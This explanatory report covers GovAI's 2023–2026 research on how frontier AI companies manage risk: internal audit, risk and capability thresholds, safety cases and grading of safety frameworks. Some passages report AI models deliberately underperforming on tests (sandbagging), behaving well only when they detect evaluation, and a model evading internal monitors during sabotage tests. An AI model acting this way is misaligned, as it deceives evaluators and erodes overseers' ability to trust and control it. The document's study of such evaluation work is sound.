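# GovAI's research on frontier AI risk management and safety frameworks, 2023 to 2025

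## Assigning responsibility for risk inside AI companies, 2023

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a nonprofit research organization in the United States, with a subsidiary in England. From 2023 to 2025, its researchers published a series of papers on how the companies that build the most capable AI systems should manage the risks of those systems, and how governments should oversee them. The main authors are Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung, Leonie Koessler, Marie Buhl and Jide Alaga.

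Schuett trained in law and now publishes as Jonas Freund. His GovAI staff page, *Jonas Freund*, lists his older papers under the new name. He leads GovAI's risk management team and regularly advises AI companies and governments, so he has some inside knowledge of the companies he writes about but is not fully independent of them.

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, so a model leaves the frontier when better ones overtake it. A safety framework is a company's written policy for keeping the risks of developing and deploying such systems acceptable. METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

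A safety framework usually has four parts. The company names capability thresholds, which are predefined abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, at which a model requires additional safety measures. It describes the evaluations it will use to determine whether a model has reached a threshold, and the safeguards it plans to have ready by then. It also commits to pause development or deployment if those safeguards are inadequate. In 2024, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all contained such a commitment.

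Risk management depends on people to choose the tests, read the results, and admit when safeguards fall short, even if they have a product to ship. GovAI's first papers on risk management in companies, in 2023, dealt with who those people should be and whom they should answer to.

### The 2023 expert survey

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of specialists on what "AGI labs" should do. The survey began in late April 2023, about five months before the first safety framework appeared. The paper uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that reaches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. By AGI labs it means OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Microsoft and Meta. Of the 92 people invited, 51 replied. Twenty-five of them worked at the labs, and most of the others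 at universities, think tanks and nonprofits. Respondents rated up to 50 statements, 20 of them optional, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

The respondents agreed with nearly all of the proposed practices. On average, 85.2% of those who rated a practice supported it, and no practice had a negative mean rating. Fifty of the 51 respondents (98%) agreed that labs should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits of their models, restrict how people use them, and hire external red teams to attack models and find their weaknesses. The least popular practice was notifying other labs before deploying powerful models, though more respondents supported it than opposed it.

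Schuett and colleagues were suspicious of such uniform agreement and attributed some of it to abstract wording. Respondents endorsed risk assessment without being told how thorough it should be, when it should start or how long a launch should wait for it. They also could not give their reasons.

The statement on internal audit described a team that assesses the lab's risk management, stays independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. Forty-four of the 51 respondents agreed (86.3%), with a mean of 1.29, which ranked the idea 36th out of 50. Lab staff agreed most strongly overall, averaging 1.54 across all statements against 1.16 for academics, but they gave internal audit only 1.12 while academics gave it 1.73. Lab staff gave higher scores to a chief risk officer (1.53) and a risk committee of the board (1.61). None of the differences between groups on single statements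 was statistically significant, and fewer people answered the two optional questions about the risk officer and the committee, so the results don't establish that people inside the labs like oversight less when it bypasses their own managers.

A quarter of respondents chose "I don't know" when asked whether labs should adopt an enterprise risk management framework, the standard corporate method for handling all of a company's risks together. The respondents were leading specialists in AI safety and governance, but many of them apparently did not know the ordinary tools of corporate risk management.

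The researchers chose people for their expertise and availability rather than at random, and they acknowledge that the list probably favored experts they already knew. They suggest that later surveys include people from safety engineering, aviation and nuclear power. The survey is decent evidence of what one fairly small community believed in the spring of 2023. It provides no evidence that any of the 50 practices works, and it did not bind the labs, since respondents spoke only for themselves.

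Respondents could also suggest practices missing from the list. One said that labs should use the three lines of defense, a corporate risk management scheme that Schuett wrote a paper about that year.

### One finding, three lines and a board

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) addresses who inside an AI company is responsible for managing the risks its systems pose. Researchers and lawyers might each assume that the other group is handling a risk. The three lines of defense model divides the work among those who run the activity that creates the risk, those who support and challenge them, and independent internal auditors. The model's origins are obscure, but it spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began recommending it in response to banks' failures at risk management.

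Suppose that a test suggests a model due for release next month can find and exploit flaws in widely used software.

The first line is responsible for dealing with the problem. At a research lab, this is the research lead in charge of the project, and at a large technology company, the product manager. They estimate how likely misuse is and how much harm it would do. To reduce the risk, they might train the model further to refuse harmful requests, limit who can use it, or tighten security around its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Responsibility extends up through the managers to a single executive, such as the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. Schuett advises against splitting it between two executives because shared responsibility is easily diluted.

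The second line consists mainly of risk management and legal or compliance staff. They have two jobs, which are somewhat in tension. They help the research lead with things the lead may not know, such as how to test properly for hacking ability or what the law requires. They also challenge the lead's work, asking whether the test was hard enough and why the team considers the remaining risk tolerable. Their senior figure is the chief risk officer, who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Schuett would generally not give this role to the safety, ethics and policy teams that many AI companies already have, because in practice those teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management.

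Internal audit, the third line, checks the work of the other two. Its staff can interview the research lead, sit in on meetings, or hire a red team to look for what the company's own testers missed. They report to the board, usually through an audit committee made up mostly of non-executive directors, who work part-time and otherwise depend on what the executives choose to tell them. In this example, the auditors might tell the directors that the hacking test covered only easy targets, and the directors could press management to repeat it before release. They could also replace a chief executive who kept putting profit before safety.

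Large technology companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet already had internal audit teams in 2023, but Schuett thought those teams often neglected the harm AI could do to society. These companies needed to "bring AI to internal audit" by forming a sub-team or assigning the subject to existing auditors. Research labs had people who understood AI but usually no internal audit team, so they needed to "bring internal audit to AI", starting by making at least one person responsible for it.

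### Widely adopted and hardly tested

The scheme is popular. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said their organization followed it. In a 2021 survey of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said they had implemented it, including 96% of those at financial institutions. Both surveys probably overstate how widely it is used. The 2015 figure excludes respondents who did not know the scheme, and surveys of internal auditors do not reach companies that have none.

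Schuett acknowledges that he found no high-quality study showing that it reduces risk. The nearest evidence concerns internal audit alone. In one survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of units without an audit. The sample was small, and the survey measured only perceptions of risk. Other studies link internal audit to stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention, but these outcomes are quite different from preventing the release of a dangerous model.

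Schuett attributes the gap to the difficulty of running randomized trials on how companies organize themselves, and of comparing companies that each implement the scheme differently. He adds that even good evidence from banking might not apply to AI companies, because they center on research and their products can cause a much broader range of harm. He would rather companies asked how to implement the scheme well than whether it works. That advice is sensible for a company already committed to the scheme, but less useful to one deciding whether to adopt it.

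The scheme also has critics. Writing about banks in 2015, Arndorfer and Minto argued that the first line often makes its money by taking risks, and that the second line tends to sit too close to the profit-makers and to lack the skill to challenge them. The quality of internal audit depends on the individuals who do it. Davies and Zhivitskaya worried that the scheme could create a false sense of security, since perhaps nobody takes responsibility when several people share it. Others complain of bureaucracy and cost. Zhivitskaya also noted that the second line may not realize it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. In the example above, the risk team might review only the test results that the research lead had picked out, without knowing that there were others.

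Schuett accepts that these are real shortcomings but denies that they invalidate the model as a whole. He argues that practitioners have improved it over the years, that the main alternatives complicate it by adding a fourth or fifth line, and that few companies have adopted those alternatives. None of this answers the point about incentives. He is more persuasive when he makes the narrower claim that a company will miss some gaps and failed controls unless it deliberately looks for them. He attributes the complaint that internal auditors arrive too late or side with management to how companies set up the function and whom they hire. He may be right, but almost any failure could be explained away like this, which is one more reason to want the missing studies. Schuett himself says that his case rests on abstract plausibility, and he asks other scholars to test it.

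### The case for an internal audit function

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) focuses on the third line, internal audit. Schuett first made the argument in May 2023 and revised it in 2024 for the journal *Risk Analysis*, when there were safety frameworks for an auditor to check.

The term "internal audit" causes confusion. People in AI often use it for any audit by a company's own staff, such as an engineer's test of a colleague's model. In corporate governance, internal audit is a specific unit that assesses risk management, is independent of senior management, and reports to the board. However good the engineer's test is, it lacks that independence and does not reach the board, because the result goes to the same managers who want to release the model.

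Schuett claims three benefits. The first is finding ineffective risk management. Companies' tests of their own models can mislead. The company may never have tested for the relevant ability, or laboratory results may not carry over to real use. The people who built the model may also interpret the results too favorably, and a sufficiently capable model might behave well only because it detects the test. Auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests and challenge convenient interpretations of the results. They could also check whether the company follows its safety framework, since a pause would be extremely expensive and everyone involved therefore has a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate.

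The second benefit is a better-informed board. The chief risk officer tells the directors how large the risk is, and the head of internal audit tells them how reliable that report is. External auditors could do some of this, but they lack context, companies hesitate to show them sensitive work, and they usually assess the company at a single point in time. Schuett's cautionary example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because directors felt he had withheld information from them. He admits that no one can know what an audit function would have changed. The example also fits his argument imperfectly, because the directors ended up resigning after criticism from inside the company and a public outcry. Auditors could have given them better evidence, but that might not have kept them on the board.

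The third benefit is that internal auditors could serve as a trusted contact for whistleblowers. An engineer who believes a model is dangerous, and whose boss threatens to fire them, could go to someone outside the boss's chain of command without leaking confidential information. Schuett notes that this is not a typical task for internal auditors.

Schuett also concedes three limits, the first of which is that the function slows the company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have delayed the release by further weeks or months. He argues that such delays can also benefit the company, noting that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The parallel is weak because investors punished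 an embarrassing error that everyone could see, and a company can become very good at avoiding such errors while it accepts a small chance of catastrophe for other people.

The second limit is that senior management can capture the audit function. Executives find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper, so Schuett wants external auditors as well. The third limit is a shortage of skills. Internal audit is of little use if its staff cannot recognize a bad evaluation, and few people know both auditing and frontier AI. Schuett suggests hiring some people from each field and training them in the other. He thinks the benefits of internal audit outweigh these limits. However, he does not trust companies to act voluntarily. He expects that regulation will eventually be necessary and may require companies to have internal audit.

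### What it would take

Schuett did not specify what the auditors would do day to day. In December 2025, Gomez, Buick and colleagues at Arcadia Impact, a London organization, addressed that question in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They were motivated partly by the EU Code of Practice, a voluntary code through which providers can show compliance with the EU AI Act. Signatories are expected to assign responsibility for assurance about how they manage the most serious risks, but the Code does not specify who should provide it.

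A company first has to decide what the auditors examine. In the earlier example of a model that can exploit software flaws, an audit of the model would check whether the test measured that ability properly. An audit of the surrounding systems would check whether the company would notice a customer misusing the model. A governance audit would check whether the person who approved the release had the authority to do so and had seen the results. Model audits give the most direct evidence, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheap and their findings last, but they can miss what happens in practice. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had its risk registers and incident policies in good order but had left a known vulnerability unpatched.

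A company can use its own staff for internal audit or hire an outside firm. An in-house team knows the company and keeps secrets inside it, but outsiders may doubt its independence. A hired firm looks more independent but has to take sensitive material outside the company's defenses. Gomez and colleagues favor a mixture, with a chief audit executive on staff who brings in specialists as needed. Companies can also change their approach over time. The British bank Monzo outsourced the whole function in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

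Timing audits is harder because professional practice is to audit high-risk areas about once a year, while Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 110 days between major model releases. An annual audit of a model's safeguards could therefore be three releases behind. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, around half the interval between releases, and every audit takes time from the safety staff who must answer the auditors' questions. Gomez and colleagues suggest yearly audits for governance, more frequent audits for whatever changes fastest, and automated monitoring where practical.

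Access may be the most difficult issue. Professional standards entitle internal auditors to see everything they need, which at a frontier developer includes model weights that could do enormous damage if stolen. Policies and organization charts show only what the company intends, so auditors who want to find out what it does also need interviews, incident records and, for some questions, access to the technical systems, perhaps in a closed environment that logs what they look at. If a company refuses, Gomez and colleagues would have the auditors openly state that they can offer only limited assurance. These proposals are theoretical and draw on other industries, because Gomez and colleagues had no frontier developer's audit function to study.

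### Whether any developer has one

In the 2024 revision, Schuett wrote that no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function, though he cautioned that he was relying on public information. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that any assurance covered company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks.

The limited public record for 2026 does not show that this has changed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, describes how the company's practices meet new legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). It provides for continuing legal and compliance reviews, which belong to the second line in Schuett's scheme, and for a fresh assessment of the framework itself at least once a year. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees the most serious risks for EU purposes, and a safety committee of the OpenAI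 Foundation's board receives major changes to the framework. The framework does not mention an internal audit function. OpenAI may have one anyway, but a section on who is responsible for managing risk would be the natural place to describe it.

Anthropic has an "Internal Audit SOX team", according to *Head of IT SOX*, a job advertisement that the site Built In took down in May 2026. SOX is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on financial reporting by public companies, and the job concerned the computer controls that such reporting depends on. That law is reason enough to have the team, whatever GovAI had recommended, and the advertisement is not evidence that anyone audits Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy on the board's behalf. In 2023 Anthropic was the kind of lab that, by Schuett's account, needed to set up internal audit. It now looks more like the companies that already have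 internal auditors and need to extend their work to AI.

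## Risk thresholds and safety cases, 2024

Internal auditors can tell a board whether the company has followed its safety framework. But if the company set its capability thresholds in the wrong places, it could stay within all of them and still expose the public to too much risk. In 2024, GovAI's researchers turned to how much risk a developer should accept and how it could show that a particular system stays within that limit.

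### Three kinds of threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish thresholds for compute, capability and risk, and give each a different job.

Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, is the easiest of these to measure. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Regulators can apply a compute threshold early, since developers know roughly how much computation they will use before training starts. But compute is a rough guide to what the finished model can do, and a worse one to the damage it might cause. Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny and some precautionary security measures.

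Capability thresholds are more closely tied to harm, and developers can test whether a model has reached them. Koessler and colleagues want them to be the main trigger for additional safeguards or a pause. They are still an imperfect proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, what resources they have, and how well society can defend itself.

A risk threshold is a limit on harm, stated in terms of likelihood and severity. For instance, a company might decide that its model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a certain size by more than a set number of percentage points. Risk thresholds are in theory the ideal basis for a decision, but nobody can yet estimate the risks of frontier AI reliably.

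Other industries already use such limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Industries that use two limits like this typically require operators whose risk falls between them to keep reducing it until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

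These figures are less authoritative than they look. The maximum annual likelihood that regulators accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or jurisdictions, and few have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. The precedents show that regulators can use numerical limits, but they are of little use in choosing one for AI.

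### From acceptable risk to a capability threshold

The usual way to use a risk threshold is to estimate an activity's risk and compare it with the threshold before going ahead. Koessler and colleagues put more weight on an indirect method. The company, or ideally a regulator, sets a risk threshold. The company then models how its system could lead to harm and uses those models to find the capability at which the risk would exceed the risk threshold. That capability becomes the capability threshold, and the company attaches safeguards to it that it estimates would bring the risk back under the risk threshold. Its staff can then mostly test for the capability, which is much easier than estimating the risk again for every release.

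An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that twenty criminal groups each have a 5% chance of attempting a major cyberattack in any given year, so that one attempt a year is expected. Without the model, 1% of attempts succeed. With it, 3% do. The model therefore adds 0.02 expected successful attacks a year, or one every fifty years. If safeguards stop 90% of that increase, the remainder is

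20 × 0.05 × (0.03 − 0.01) × 0.1 = 0.002 attacks a year.

A company with a limit of 0.005 additional attacks a year could release this model with the safeguards but not without them. The company can use the same arithmetic to set the capability threshold. Without safeguards, the limit allows the success rate to rise by only half a percentage point, so the company needs safeguards for any model that would raise the rate above 1.5%.

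If the groups attempted attacks three times as often as the company estimated, the remaining increase would be 0.006, and the release would fail the test even though the model and its safeguards were the same. If the model had prompted the extra attempts, the increase would be 0.008.

An AI company is badly placed to know the number that changed the answer. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do, but governments hold the intelligence on malicious actors.

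Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried a calculation of this form with real data, multiplying attempts by the probability of success and the harm per success. They started from an estimate that cybercrime without AI causes $500 billion of harm a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That is a tenfold range before accounting for AI's effect, and a factor of three was enough to reverse the decision in the invented example. They describe their parameter values as illustrative, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support any number.

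### Inform, but not determine

Because the estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. Exceeding one might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more thorough evaluations, but it would not automatically block a release. A company could even keep a capability threshold that its estimates suggest is too lax, if the capability is very beneficial or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. This is reasonable given the uncertainty, but it gives a company that wants to release a model plenty of room to do so, especially if nobody outside management sees the estimate.

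The best argument for risk thresholds is that they directly concern what people care about, which is the likelihood and severity of harm. A capability threshold can restrict a harmless ability or miss a harmful one. In 2024, companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that was. Risk thresholds can also measure different dangers in the same unit, which helps a company avoid spending heavily on a small cyber risk while neglecting a larger biological one. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates would achieve this even without thresholds.

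They also argue that tying decisions to a threshold forces a company to act on its risk estimates, and that setting the threshold in advance prevents it from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. But a company can still adjust its estimate to meet the threshold, and an engineer under pressure to ship could probably find a reason to do so. In the invented example, assuming that safeguards stop 80% of the increase rather than 70% lowers the estimate from 0.006 attacks a year, which is over the limit, to 0.004, which is under it.

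Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify the estimates, or that companies bring in outside assessors and ask each one about a single step on the path to harm. These measures would help, but an assessor of one step still relies on the company to map the path honestly.

Capability thresholds also give companies an incentive to understate danger. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that perverse incentives were one reason Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. This problem is a reason for outside checks on both risk and capability thresholds. It gives little reason to prefer capability thresholds, except that a test result is harder to manipulate than a guess about criminals'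 intentions.

The remaining argument for risk thresholds is flexibility. A regulator that sets a threshold does not have to prescribe safeguards that may soon be obsolete, and companies have a reason to invent better and cheaper ones. However, the regulator has to examine each company's risk estimates case by case, which takes a lot of expertise.

Critics also object that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its developers to foresee or take responsibility for them all. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can limit which harms count, perhaps starting with single events that cause large-scale harm and involve no other company that could be held responsible. This limit makes the task manageable but leaves out harms that build up gradually.

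Another objection is that setting a limit means deciding how much a human life is worth and how cautious to be when little is known. Koessler and colleagues reply convincingly that companies already make these judgments, without saying so, whenever they release a model. Because limits depend on such judgments, they also consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set them.

The most serious objection to risk thresholds is still that the risk estimates are unreliable, and none of the arguments in favor overcomes it. There are few past incidents to learn from, the worst outcomes are rare, and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. Koessler and colleagues accept this and give thresholds a supporting role until the estimates improve, but they leave open how good the estimates would have to be for thresholds to play a larger one.

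### What experts and developers say about numbers

In September and October 2024, GovAI and the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, surveyed other experts about thresholds. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 people, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Participants rated up to 98 statements from −2 to 2, the same scale as in the 2023 survey. A separate public consultation drew 45 participants.

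The experts agreed that risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions (a mean of 1.22). The mean was 0.00 on whether exceeding a threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment. These results broadly match the position of Koessler and colleagues, although a mean of zero can conceal strong disagreement. Koessler and colleagues most favor using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but support for this was weaker (0.56). Private-sector participants were slightly negative about it (−0.08), while everyone else leaned in favor (0.70).

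Respondents were lukewarm about quantitative or semi-quantitative thresholds (mean 0.62), and 32.2% neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest share for any statement. They worried that companies would downplay risks to stay under a threshold (1.44) and that reliable ways of estimating risk were lacking (1.23). They firmly rejected letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43).

The survey had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that it may have implied they were. Some participants in the consultation also already knew GovAI's case, since the resource they recommended most often was the paper by Koessler and colleagues.

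At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk but left themselves free to define these by capability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers most often do so. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", as Anterola and colleagues quote it, but gives no figure. OpenAI describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI a score of 0% for a fully quantitative risk tolerance.

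In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. It uses numbers for one capability, the automation of AI research, where a doubling of the pace of AI progress can count as crossing the threshold, but it describes risk in words. In a later system card, the report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and readers cannot tell how large that change is.

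Anthropic has replaced fixed safety levels with a recommendation that developers at certain thresholds make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. GovAI proposed something similar in 2024, using the older term "safety case".

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the technique in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and industries such as aviation and rail later adopted it. After a series of accidents, people had begun to doubt that following design rules was enough to make a plant or railway safe.

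*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adapted the safety case to AI. A safety framework covers all of a company's frontier systems, while a safety case covers one. In it, the developer must record that it followed its framework and also explain why doing so makes that system safe enough.

A safety case has four components. The objective defines "safe enough", for example as less than a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims, and evidence such as test results or expert judgment supports them. The scope sets out the conditions under which the case holds: who can use the system, with what safeguards, and how much users can improve it before the developer has to write a new case. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

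Within a company, one team would write the case and another would try to find fault with it before executives decided on a release. Staff would then update it as they learned how people used the system. Governments could ask to see safety cases to stay informed, or use them to judge whether a developer had met a legal duty to manage risk, as regulators do for nuclear plants. Compared with specific rules, this approach can keep up with the technology, and it leaves the work of finding adequate safeguards to the companies that know most about them. But it relies heavily on the reviewer's judgment, and outsiders may struggle to scrutinize a long, technical and partly secret document. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the approach suits frontier AI, where the technology changes quickly and only a few well-funded companies would bear the cost.

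The paper identifies two technical obstacles to AI safety cases. There is no agreed method for writing one or judging whether it is adequate, and nobody knows how to show that a system with seriously dangerous capabilities is safe. The paper argues that developers should not wait for a method, since one will develop through writing safety cases, but it warns decision-makers not to rely on the early attempts. It also says that a developer that cannot produce an adequate case for a very dangerous system should not deploy it.

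The institutional obstacles are setting up a review process with the right incentives, finding reviewers with enough expertise and time, and involving third parties. These matter because people who set out to argue that their own system is safe tend to conclude that it is. One remedy is to have an outsider write the opposing case. Like the three lines of defense, safety cases are popular with practitioners but have little empirical evidence behind them. Critics say safety cases can create a false sense of assurance.

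### The cyber inability template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration between GovAI and the UK AI Safety Institute, works through a safety case based on an inability argument in detail. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not do serious harm even without safeguards.

The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues avoid putting a number on "unacceptable" because a number would suggest more rigor than is yet possible. They divide attacks into novel and conventional. A developer can't test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so it has to monitor for them after release and be ready to take the model offline.

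For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to match a cybersecurity apprentice's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer focuses on the easiest attacks, reasoning that an AI model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

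The developer chooses proxy tasks to avoid testing this on a real power grid. In the example these are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. Evaluators compare the model's results with what people at different skill levels can do. They also have to show that a low score reflects the model's real limits, rather than poor tools or instructions, or "sandbagging", in which the model deliberately does worse than it could. If the scores stay below the apprentice's level and the evaluators rule out these other explanations, the developer concludes that the model cannot give the non-expert dangerous help.

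The weakest step is from risk models to proxy tasks. Evaluators can repeat a test and check its scores, but they have no comparable way to check that a model that fails it would be of no use to a real attacker. Volunteers in an experiment do not have a criminal's motives or constraints, and Goemans and colleagues admit that the lack of reliable data on how much AI helps people weakens the whole case. Evaluators may also be tempted to choose tasks that the model is bad at. The template covers whether a model makes attackers more skilled but leaves for future work whether it lets them attack more often, even though more frequent attacks were enough to exceed the limit in the invented example.

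The evaluation step has also become less reliable since 2024, when Goemans and colleagues thought existing models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming in tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its model GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. This makes a low score less reassuring, although it does not show that a model would sandbag on its own initiative.

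The inability argument no longer works for cyber risk from the most capable models of 2026. It fails once a developer cannot rule out the dangerous capability, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers were already in or near that position with some of their models in 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classed all three models in that family as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical. Astra reached Critical in September. According to OpenAI, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, so there is little point in asking whether it could help a novice match an apprentice.

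Anthropic's releases also depend on safeguards. The company offered one model in two forms. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, is blocked from high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks those restrictions and is available only to a few trusted partners.

Inability arguments still have some use for weaker models and other dangers. None of the GPT-5.6 models reached OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement. But Buhl and colleagues predicted that developers would eventually have to argue that their safeguards work, and warned that the evidence for such arguments was much less developed. OpenAI's case for releasing Astra relies partly on tests of whether users can trick the model into harmful actions, and partly on monitoring what it does. In the same document, OpenAI reports that Astra can sometimes evade the company's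 internal monitors when researchers ask it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

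## Grading company safety frameworks, 2024 to 2026

Before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks. At the summit, 16 companies, including those three, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to have a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A few others joined later. Most kept the promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that published a framework and names six, including Mistral AI and Inflection AI, that promised one but did not produce it.

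However, a company could keep its promise with a poor framework, and there was no agreed way to tell good frameworks from bad ones.

### A rubric with seven criteria

In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (September 2024), Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a way for governments, researchers and civil society to judge companies' safety frameworks. They hoped that public grades would push companies to compete on safety, and that practice at grading would help regulators who might one day be required by law to grade the frameworks.

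The rubric has three categories. Effectiveness covers whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. Adherence covers whether the company will follow it. Assurance covers whether outsiders can have confidence in both. The categories contain seven criteria, which graders apply using 21 indicators.

| Category | Criterion | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Clear causal pathways from the framework's measures to acceptable risk; empirical evidence for them; expert agreement |
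| Effectiveness | Robustness | Safety margins; overlapping methods; stress tests; regular revision |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Difficulty of the commitments; the company's competence; resources |
| Adherence | Compliance | Clear ownership; incentives; monitoring; oversight |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Staff's access to resources; their autonomy |
| Assurance | Transparency | Clarity; comprehensiveness; stated reasons |
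| Assurance | External scrutiny | Expert review; audits of implementation |

Graders give a framework a grade from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard") on each criterion. The grade depends on how fully it satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the company's effort is in proportion to the stakes.

Grading a safety framework leaves much to the grader's judgment, as a clause OpenAI added to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 shows. The clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable ones, but only if doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" (quoted in Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, 2025). OpenAI must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

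Suppose two graders mark this clause for transparency. The clause does well on stated reasons, because OpenAI explains that a rival's unsafe model limits what its own safeguards can achieve. But it is unclear, because "meaningfully" could cover a small increase in risk or a fairly large one, and incomplete, because OpenAI does not explain how it would assess the rival's safeguards. One grader might give the clause a C for satisfying the core of the criterion, and the other a D for satisfying it only in part. Even if they agreed about every word, they could give different marks, because someone who thinks AI could kill millions of people will expect more effort than someone who doubts it.

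Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria are hard to measure, that neighboring grades are hard to tell apart, and that few people have the expertise to grade well. They suggest three ways to apply the rubric. A survey, ideally of more than 20 independent experts, is the cheapest. In a Delphi study, the experts also meet to discuss their grades and can then revise them, although they may defer to the most prominent person rather than to the best argument. An audit is the best way to judge adherence because auditors can see confidential documents and interview staff, but it takes longer and depends on the company's cooperation.

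They also advise against combining the seven grades into one. A framework with top marks for everything except effectiveness would be no good, since the company would be faithfully following a plan that does not work. For anyone who wants a single score anyway, they suggest multiplying the categories instead of adding them. With invented scores out of 4, a framework that gets 1 for effectiveness and 4 for each of the others has the same total as one that gets 3 for all three, but its product is 16 rather than 27. Their sample formula includes weights:

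(w₁ × effectiveness) × (w₂ × adherence) × (w₃ × assurance)

These weights don't affect how frameworks compare, because they multiply every framework's score by the same amount. To make effectiveness count for more, a grader would have to raise the effectiveness score to a power.

Alaga and colleagues gave sample grades to five hypothetical frameworks and did not grade any company, so their paper provides no evidence on whether real graders would agree with one another.

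### Scores for real companies

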